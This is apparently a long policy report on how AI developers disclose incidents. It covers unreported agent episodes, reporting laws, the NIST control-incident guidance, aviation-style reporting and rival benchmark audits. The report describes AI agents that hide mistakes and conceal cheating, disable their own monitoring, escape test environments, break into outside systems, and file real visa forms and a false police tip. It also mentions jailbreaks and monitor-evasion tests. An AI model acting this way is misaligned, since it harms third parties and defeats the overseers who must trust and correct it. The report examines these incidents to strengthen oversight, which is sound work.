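OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki episode of spring 2026 but did not make it public. AI agents added roughly 17,000 posts to the site, DSEwiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

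The Standard (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the public software package repository RubyGems, only after third parties published them. A company that confirms what outsiders have already found adds detail to the record but gives readers little reason to believe it would have reported the incident otherwise.

OpenAI argued that the wiki activity was not a security incident, and the existing rules give this some support. OpenAI has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI also had its own written process, a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on identifying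 "critical safety incidents" and reporting them externally. California's law uses the same term for a narrow class of very serious events, so a process built around that definition could easily miss the wiki activity.

The reporting framework that OpenAI released on 16 September fills part of this gap. Employees can flag a possible incident, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. OpenAI says it designed the process to allow publication before anyone has fully explained the behaviour, which removes a common excuse for delay. But OpenAI still makes the decision, and outsiders cannot see the cases it turns down. It could partly fix this by publishing how many cases employees flagged each quarter, how many it rejected and why.

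Six reports accompanied the framework, the earliest dating from October 2025. They describe, among other things, models that hid mistakes from users, left instructions for future versions of themselves, and uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them. In one case an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. These incidents are embarrassing to publish, but OpenAI chose which reports to release. It warned that the six did not include every case it knew about, did not cover the full range of severity, and were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

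### California's count

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint states that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation.

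If the numbers are right, the public knew of at most 34% of the incidents that OpenAI had counted. Some of the others may have been minor or still under investigation, so the company did not necessarily hide them. The two counts may also use different units, since one training run can involve hundreds of agents. IBTimes UK notes that the figure of 80 does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Bonta was less careful in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, where he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

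Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the reply of OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out his company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and its new framework. He did not explain the difference between 27 and 80 in that statement. A list of the unpublished incidents, with a date, a short description and a reason for non-disclosure for each, would settle most of the question. An outside auditor could check the list without publishing it.

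*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports about 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together between July and October. By the writer's own tally, the likely total is over 80. These numbers are similar to California's but don't confirm them, because the article covers four companies and California's figures cover only one. Mitiga also stands to benefit if customers worry about rogue agents.

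Even OpenAI's internal count may be too low. According to the lawsuit, the company reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. An agent that can do this can keep its own misbehaviour out of the record even if no manager decides to hide it.

### Three dates for every incident

Anthropic's October disclosures let us separate how long a company took to notice an incident from how long it took to tell anyone. In the first case, a model could not use the practice copy of a government form it was supposed to complete, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the State Department received 20 visa applications this way. It processed none of them, and nobody had hacked its systems. The second case is the false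 tip to the Philadelphia police, for which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) gives exact dates.

| | Event | Detection | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Unclear, probably during a review that began in July 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| One visa application | May 2026 | As above | 8 October 2026 |
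| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

The visa dates come from PJ Media, a conservative outlet that cites a State Department official. Hoefer gives the same months without a year. If PJ Media is right, more than 13 months passed between the first applications and the notice.

The police tip took 72 days to find and another nine to report. A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have saved at most eight of the 81 days, so most of the improvement would have to come from better monitoring. Faster detection seems possible for at least some kinds of event. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected an agent's 20 September escape within minutes, although the run continued for another two hours.

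Other developers were slow too. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its Gemini model in May. These intervals do not all measure the same thing, so ranking companies by speed would be misleading.

Anthropic deserves some credit for approaching the government itself to make the visa disclosure. But its public account did not name the agency that received the form, and the State Department supplied the number of applications separately. Anthropic also said that the model in the police case was apparently producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. That may be correct, but it is Anthropic's interpretation of its own model's behavior. Reports would be more useful if they separated the model's actions from the developer's explanation and included enough of the transcript for readers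 to judge that explanation.

Anthropic has sometimes been more critical of itself. When it assessed several break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests, it identified "recklessness" and a tendency to disregard evidence that the models were on the real internet. It also let METR review the incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

### How a search changes the count

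Anthropic found those break-ins because its rival OpenAI had disclosed one in July. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reported. The search missed a batch of transcripts. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system.

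Before July, Anthropic's public record contained none of these incidents. The models had not become more dangerous by September, but anyone comparing the counts might have thought they had. A developer should therefore publish how many runs it searched, how it searched them and which ones it left out.

It is also hard to tell what a company could have known earlier. Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, which worked with it on the tests, had seen unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. Anthropic's first reply did not address the question, and the office asked again in a follow-up letter. The answer matters for any deadline that starts at discovery, because an alert that nobody followed up may or may not count as discovery.

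Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a company's search finds n₁ incidents, outsiders find n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a company finds 40 incidents, and victims and researchers find ten, six of which are on the company's list. The company has then found 60% of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it has found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 67, and its list is missing about 27. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only ten outside cases. The 95% interval for the company's share runs from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between 46 and 153.

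The method also assumes that the two searches are independent. But outsiders tend to notice conspicuous incidents, which the company is likely to have noticed too, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low.

An embedded evaluator could avoid this problem by planting artificial incidents in the logs. If the company's monitors flag 15 of 20 planted incidents, they catch about 75% of incidents of that kind. The planted incidents would have to resemble real ones, and the staff who run the monitors should not know which ones are planted.

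This measures only the incidents the company detects. If it detects 75% of incidents and publishes 34% of those, the public record contains about 26% of all incidents. Better monitoring could raise that share to at most 34%, while publishing every detected incident would raise it to 75%.

### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty, and its code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's definitions.

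| | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that causes death, injury or catastrophic harm | A "serious incident", such as death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California |
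| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| **Recipient** | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

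*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold for mandatory reporting. The text of the law, SB 53, makes this understandable, though it sounds absurd for an attack by hundreds of agents on another company. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

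The first is unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there is no report that anyone was hurt and no sign that damage came near $1 billion.

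The remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach arguably came close to qualifying, since ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But a developer would have to find both that the model had deceived it and that the risk of catastrophe was materially higher, and the developer makes that initial judgement alone.

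New York's shorter deadline would not help with a similar breach, because it applies only to events that meet the definition. The EU's rules cover more incidents, and OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI criticizes the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a notification, and for not requiring developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

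### A definition based on crossing a boundary

The federal guidance of 16 October defines incidents by what the agent did rather than by how much harm followed. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (National Law Review, 2026) explains the guidance's two new terms. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. A control near miss is an event that made such an incident imminent or reasonably foreseeable but did not lead to one.

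By this definition the Hugging Face breach is clearly an incident, and Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like one too. The wiki posts probably qualify if the agents were not supposed to write to outside sites, though OpenAI could dispute whether they were "significant". An agent's attempt to leave its test environment would often be a near miss if a working barrier stopped it.

An event does not count as a control incident if its primary cause is a model following an adversary's instructions, such as hidden text on a web page telling any visiting agent to send out its files. The distinction is sensible for research, since a tricked model and a model that acts on its own need different fixes. But it gives developers a reason to blame a hidden instruction whenever they can find one. Developers should therefore use the report form for both kinds of event and include the evidence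 for their classification.

The guidance also recommends keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, model versions and the agents' rejected actions, as far as an investigation needs them. Under the guidance, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent used those systems only to reach another target. After meeting their legal duties, developers should voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the National Security Agency.

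The guidance does not discuss legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review's contributors advise companies to preserve that protection by having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. This is ordinary legal advice, but if every developer followed it, the most informative documents about each incident would be the hardest for outsiders to obtain.

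MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response handbook. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, which can do harm even without a security breach.

### Sharing without a legal duty

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes formal reports to a government from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A developer might tell other engineers about a failure that it would hesitate to describe to a prosecutor.

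*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a plan by an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to set up a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The draft provides for confidential reports, includes near misses and calls for independent governance. Independence is important because Nvidia supplies most of the companies that would file reports and is buying the victim of the best-known incident. Confidential reports could help other developers fix the same weakness, but customers would learn nothing from them unless the exchange also published summaries.

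Singapore's proposed pilot could collect reports from the governments and businesses that use the models. These reports would not depend on the developer's willingness to disclose incidents, and they would provide the second list needed to estimate how many incidents are missing. They would still leave out most of what happens during training.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, published two days after OpenAI's framework, argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that agents had attacked, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already required reports. The table lists the brief's seven recommendations beside cases from 2026 that seem relevant to them.

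| Recommendation | A relevant case |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | A spam filter stopped the false police tip before investigators saw it |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach took place during an evaluation |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided which dates and subjects METR and Redwood could investigate |
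| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Anthropic found the January break-in by searching old transcripts |
| Try out safe harbours, which limit penalties for early and candid reports | The count that OpenAI gave investigators now appears in a lawsuit against it |
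| Require plans for repairs, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring |

The recommendation on preserving data seems the most basic, because investigators cannot examine transcripts that the company has deleted. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since an inspector can ask for the logs from a random day and see whether they exist.

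Mandatory reports of near misses are harder to design. The agents that targeted Epoch AI sent tens of thousands of requests to a decoy within hours. If every blocked attempt required its own report, developers would spend their time writing reports and the government would receive more than it could read. A workable rule would treat related attempts as one event and require developers to report the worst events promptly and individually, and the rest as monthly totals.

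Making agents traceable may do the most to change developers' incentives to report incidents. If every agent carried an identifier that a victim could trace to its developer, concealing an incident would be riskier, and a developer that expected to be exposed would have more reason to report it first. But an agent trying to avoid detection may remove the identifier, so the developer would have to attach it at a point the agent cannot control, such as the gateway through which its traffic leaves the company.

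### How pilots report their own mistakes

The usual model for protected reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

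The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. The system works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a description of an unsafe event. The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip.
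2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or whoever can remove it, without naming the reporter. They may also call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter. It keeps no copy.
4. The analysts remove names and other identifying details, and put the report in a database that anyone can search.
5. If the FAA learns of the event from another source and finds a violation, the reporter can show the strip. The FAA then normally imposes no fine or suspension, although the finding itself stands.

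The protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, the reporter filed within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it, and the FAA had not found another violation by the same person in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached. FAA rules forbid using any other report to NASA as evidence for a penalty.

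Aviation workers now file roughly 100,000 reports a year with NASA, which is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a recipient that cannot punish them. The total does not show how many mistakes they leave out, and NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

### Would the same system work for AI?

Removing names from incident reports works in aviation because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and a report that an agent broke into a model-hosting site to look for test answers would identify OpenAI to anyone who reads the news. Removing names, as NASA does, could hide which employee wrote a report, but it would seldom hide which company the report was about. Protection for developers would have to come from limits on how others may use the report.

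Pilots and AI workers also have different reasons to fear reporting. A pilot worries about the FAA, and NASA's receipt helps with that. An engineer at an AI company is more likely to worry about losing her job, as happened to the researchers OpenAI dismissed. California's law protects some employees who disclose a catastrophic danger, but an agent that fills a wiki with messages probably doesn't qualify as one. A system for AI workers would therefore need to protect them from their employers and cover less serious events.

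Besides voluntary reports, aviation has radar tracking, flight data recorders and mandatory accident reports from airlines. A pilot who breaks an altitude limit knows that a controller may have seen it, and so has a reason to file a report in return for leniency. An AI developer often holds the only evidence of an incident. Without mandatory logs and inspections, it would gain little from a similar promise of leniency, because it could stay silent.

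The main moral objection is that protection shields wrongdoing. A careless company might report each accident, collect its immunity and carry on. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer R in penalties and lost business, while being caught after staying silent costs S. If outsiders would discover the incident with probability q, reporting is the cheaper choice when

R ≤ q × S

If reporting an incident costs the company R = 3, and hiding it costs S = 10 with a probability of discovery of q = 0.2, silence has an expected cost of 2, so the company stays silent. A safe harbour that cuts R to 1 makes reporting worthwhile. But the objection is right that the company then has less reason to prevent the next incident, because each one costs it 1 instead of 2.

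A government can offset the effect by also making concealment more expensive. If R falls only to 2 and S rises to 15, silence has an expected cost of 3, so the company reports. Each incident still costs it 2, so it has as much reason to prevent incidents as before, and the record is more complete.

Aviation's exclusions deal with another part of the objection, but they need changes for AI. Protection should not cover a company that knowingly ran a test without the promised isolation, deleted logs or reported only after a victim had complained. It also should not stop victims from claiming compensation. The five-year rule would be too strict for a company, since one developer can have dozens of incidents in a year. A regulator could instead withdraw protection when a failure recurs after the developer said it had fixed it.

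NIST could play a role like NASA's, because it sets standards and does not punish companies. The October guidance already invites developers to send reports to NIST, but the guidance is voluntary, so it cannot stop a prosecutor or another agency from using them. According to California's complaint, the figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own answers to investigators. The state may have good reasons to use that figure, but other developers' lawyers have probably noticed and are likely to advise counting incidents as narrowly as the law allows.

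## Can rival companies check each other?

A developer's lawyers may advise it to count its incidents narrowly, but its competitors would gladly use a broader definition. Competitors also know how a company can inflate a benchmark score, because they are tempted to do the same.

### Skill, motive and silence

A rival developer has engineers who test advanced models every day, and it can afford the computing power for a large test. It may also win customers by exposing a false score. Independent auditors usually have less money and, as METR admitted, some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

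An accusation can damage a competitor even if it later turns out to be wrong, so a rival may exaggerate a small fault or present an honest mistake as fraud.

It may also keep quiet. Suppose two developers each know that the other inflates its scores. Exposing the other brings a one-time gain a. The other then retaliates, so in every later round the accuser loses s, the benefit of having its own scores left alone. Silence pays if

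δ × s / (1 − δ) ≥ a

For the company with δ = 0.76, this holds whenever s is at least 32% of a. The patience that helps a company keep a promise of honesty can therefore help it keep an unspoken agreement to ignore cheating. Such an agreement is harder to maintain among more companies. If five competitors know about a false score and each has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will.

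### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

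Both companies used the interface open to any paying software developer, so neither shared model parameters or internal logs. Each relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models because these would have interfered with the tests. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

| | Anthropic on OpenAI's models | OpenAI on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengths** | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Claude or better overall | Claude was about as good as o3, or slightly better, at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them |
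| **Weaknesses** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan attacks or make drugs, usually after a simple request | Claude resisted jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| **Other findings** | Every model except o3, including Claude, had some trouble with flattering users | Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts, and was often wrong when it did answer |

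Each company's report both praised and criticised its rival, so neither looks like a smear. The companies may have softened their criticism because each knew the other was about to publish too. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because they don't know what the companies left out.

The exercise also revealed a less obvious problem, which is that rival inspectors know their own models best. Anthropic ran many of its tests in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful task without a monitor noticing, Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to their setup, which discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between steps.

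One of OpenAI's tests favored Claude instead. It replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

An unfamiliar setup is a particular concern in tests for dangerous capabilities, because a rival that runs the model badly may accidentally produce the low score the developer already has a reason to prefer. The developer could supply a working setup, and the rival could then try to get the model to perform better than the developer had.

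The companies also took a fairly small risk. OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the reports came out, so it could answer several criticisms by pointing to its newer model. Evaluating an unreleased model just before its launch would have tested the companies' willingness to accept bad news much more severely.

Neither report gave a date for a second round, and it is unclear whether the companies have held one. OpenAI wrote that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing because it takes a lot of organising, and thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

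A company can also use access to its models as leverage over a rival. According to Wired, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in the weeks between the tests and the reports, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests, but it had no known obligation to do so.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

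Developers also exchange safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026 testimony, its executive director named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members (Meserole, 2026).

According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, such as new jailbreaks; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. The Forum says in its *Progress Update* that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

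The sharing is voluntary. A comment on a discussion forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know whether or how the Forum would enforce it. They also cannot tell how soon a member is supposed to warn the others, or whether anyone would notice if it never did.

None of the three categories is specifically for incidents. If a developer's agents break into another company, the break-in might count as evidence of a dangerous ability, but nothing in the public description requires members to report it to each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections for sharing. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI warned other members about the Hugging Face attack before announcing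 its role.

The best-documented exchange is about companies outside the Forum. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were sharing information about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which can be much cheaper than starting from scratch. It is "adversarial" when done without permission, often by sending the existing model huge numbers of questions. The three companies hope the shared information will help them recognise such campaigns and identify who is behind them.

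OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The exchange suggests that rivals can cooperate when they share an opponent and their disclosures don't embarrass them. A company would need a different motive to tell a competitor that its own benchmark score was wrong.

### Certified auditors and a ban on "benchmark specials"

Computer makers have dealt with this problem through the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry group founded in 1988. The TPC tests how quickly a system handles business transactions and how much the system costs.

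Before a company publishes a result on TPC-C, the TPC's best-known test, it must hire a TPC-certified auditor to check it. The company also publishes a full description of the system, including the price, and other members then have 60 days to challenge the result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but here competitors can read the whole configuration and have a reason to look for mistakes.

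In 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding a special option to its database to raise its scores on an earlier test. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which the TPC then changed. According to Tech Monitor, the new guidelines, called Clause 0, were meant to stop "benchmark specials", products or features that exist mainly to do well on the test. The TPC identifies them by asking, for example, whether the feature is documented, whether the company supports it, and whether customers would use it for anything besides the test. A version of Llama 4 tuned for arena voters and unavailable to customers would have had trouble meeting these criteria.

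The TPC punished Oracle in 2009 for a different offence: advertising in The Wall Street Journal and The Economist that its systems were faster than IBM's before it had published an official result. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) announced a fine and ordered corrective action. eWeek's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (2009) reported that the fine was $10,000. iTnews' *Oracle fined $11,500 over misleading ads*, which gives the fine in Australian dollars, reported that Oracle also had to stop the advertisement and take down the accompanying web page.

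Within a few weeks, Oracle published a result that beat IBM's, so its claim was probably true. The TPC punished Oracle for making the claim before anyone could check it, which is much easier to establish than an intention to mislead. The fine hardly mattered to Oracle, which had surely spent more on the advertisement, but the public reprimand gave IBM's sales staff something to show customers.

Companies still found ways around the rules. IT Jungle (2004) describes how the TPC let them simulate users with software but required them to include the cost of real terminals in the system's price. They soon came up with special low-cost terminals.

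### Peer review at SPEC

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), also founded in 1988, depends more heavily on rivals. Its main processor test, SPEC CPU 2017, has no independent auditor. In the test's rules, SPEC (2020) assumes the tester is honest but expects that other people can buy the same system and get nearly the same score. The tester runs each program either three times and reports the median, or twice and reports the slower result. Either method leaves less room for luck than publishing the best of 27.

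SPEC (2024) sets out how its members review a result:

1. A company submits the score with a description of the hardware, software and settings.
2. Committee members, who often work for competitors, usually have two weeks to examine it. The main reviewer should not be a supplier of technology that affected the score.
3. The committee can ask for corrections or vote that the result breaks the rules. The company may appeal to a steering committee and then to SPEC's board.
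4. If the committee finds a violation after publication, SPEC replaces the score with "NC", for non-compliant, and explains why.

A competitor that discovers a new technique while reviewing a result for SPEC may not publish scores that use it until at least a day after the normal review and publication period. This gives companies some protection when they reveal their methods. Companies can publish scores without SPEC's review, but any member may then demand the raw files. The company must provide them within ten working days, and the information becomes public.

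SPEC's best-known recent case involved a compiler, the software that turns source code into processor instructions. In February 2024, SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler included an optimization, based on advance knowledge of one of the test programs, that sped up that program but would help few others. SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, and said it would publish no more results that used the technique.

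Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that the technique raised the overall score by up to 9%. That score is the geometric mean of the results from ten programs, so a 9% increase due to one program means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4). SPEC publishes all ten results, so such a jump is visible. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected system with a newer one that used a later compiler. The newer system was faster on nine programs and slower on the tenth, the one Intel's compiler had targeted.

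The ruling corrected the record, but late. The affected compilers dated from 2022 and 2023, and results on SPEC's website normally go through peer review, so reviewers had presumably approved many results that relied on the technique. ServeTheHome also notes that SPEC added the warnings only after Intel had removed the technique. SPEC kept the old scores in its database with the warning attached, and it did not ban Intel's compilers. SPEC (2025) lists a December 2025 result for a system that used a later version of the compiler.

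The system also allows some selective disclosure. When SPEC launches a new test, it can let the first participants see one another's scores for 24 hours and withdraw their own. It does not keep the withdrawn scores. This is less harmful than the same practice on Chatbot Arena, because anyone can later buy the computer and run the test.

### MLPerf's shared deadline

MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Nvidia, Google, Intel and AMD have all taken part. MLPerf does not measure the models' abilities, but its review process would suit AI developers well.

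Companies submit their results, code and logs by the same deadline. Before publication, they can examine each other's submissions and raise objections, which a committee of participants considers. A company may have to correct or withdraw a result. In the "closed" division, everyone has to use an equivalent model, and the rules forbid software that recognises the test and treats it differently.

Because the companies share a deadline, one that makes a frivolous objection knows that its competitors are reading its own code that week and could retaliate. The shared deadline also lets companies agree not to object to each other's code, but this is risky when several other companies can see the same files and MLCommons later publishes them.

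### How banks bent a shared number

Competitors can also corrupt a record together. For decades, the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) determined the interest on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, a panel of large banks reported the interest rate each expected to pay to borrow from the others. When the panel for the dollar rate had 16 banks, the organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

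Averaging only the middle eight figures limited how far one extreme figure could move LIBOR, but it did not prevent small, deliberate shifts. Suppose 16 banks would honestly report rates from 3.00% to 3.15%, in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight average 3.075%. If the bank at 3.11% reports 2.90% instead, its figure is discarded, but a lower figure replaces it in the middle group and the average falls to 3.065%. On a three-month contract worth $10 billion, that difference is worth $250,000. If the four highest banks in the middle group all report 2.90%, the average falls to 3.035% and the difference is worth $1 million.

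Investigators found that traders at several banks had asked the colleagues who submitted the figures to raise or lower them for profit. Some had also made arrangements with traders at other banks. During the financial crisis, Barclays reported low figures to avoid looking weak. It paid about £290 million to British and American authorities in 2012, and other banks later paid more.

Each bank's LIBOR figures were public, and in 2008 The Wall Street Journal questioned them by comparing them with the cost of insuring the same banks' debts. But a bank was reporting what it thought a loan would cost, often without taking one out, so nobody could repeat the measurement and prove it wrong. The first large penalty came in 2012. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based mainly on actual transactions.

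| | TPC and SPEC | MLPerf | LIBOR before 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can someone else repeat the measurement?** | Yes, with the same system | Yes, if the system is available | No, because it was often an estimate |
| **What is published with the number?** | Hardware, software and settings | Code, logs and settings | Each bank's figure, without evidence |
| **Who can challenge it?** | Other members | Other participants | Nobody outside the banks had the evidence |

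The two groups of companies also had different incentives. IBM loses sales when Oracle's score is too high, so it has a reason to object. In the financial crisis, all the banks wanted to look healthy, and a bank that accused another of understating its figures would have drawn attention to its own.

### Applying the rules to AI

AI benchmarks are most like the hardware tests. A rival gains from exposing an inflated score, and it can rerun a public benchmark on any model it can download or buy access to. Suppose repeated runs of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a rival averages ten of them. An honestly reported single score would exceed that average by three or more points only about once in 500 cases.

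To rerun a rival's test, a company needs the settings and exact model version, which developers rarely publish in full. Developers would also have to give competitors the test logs within a fixed time of a request and keep the tested version available. SPEC can replace a score with "NA" if an important component disappears for 30 days or more during the first 90 days of availability. A similar rule for AI would discourage companies from submitting a special version for ranking and then withdrawing it.

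Rivals cannot rerun a secret test without seeing the questions. They could challenge a result by asking the custodian to rerun the test. The challenger would pay for the rerun and get a refund if the challenge succeeded.

Audits are harder for rivals to check because an auditor's conclusion about a company's safeguards depends on judgement and confidential evidence, and no developer will let a competitor search its training data. Rivals could still repeat the parts of an audit that use a public model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A competitor may also know which logs would show that a test was discarded, even if it should never read them. It could suggest questions to an embedded evaluator, who would investigate without telling it the details.

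Incident reports look more like LIBOR. A competitor cannot rerun an incident that happened inside another company's network, and the evidence is usually secret. Every developer also wants the public to think that its agents rarely escape control. A company that accuses a rival of hiding incidents invites questions about its own reporting, so rivals have a common interest in keeping the number of reported incidents low.

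One company's disclosure can also prompt a rival to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to look for similar cases and publish them. But the first company to disclose can't be sure that others will follow, and they may benefit from its embarrassment. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing to search their logs with the same method over the same period and to give a custodian the results by a common deadline.

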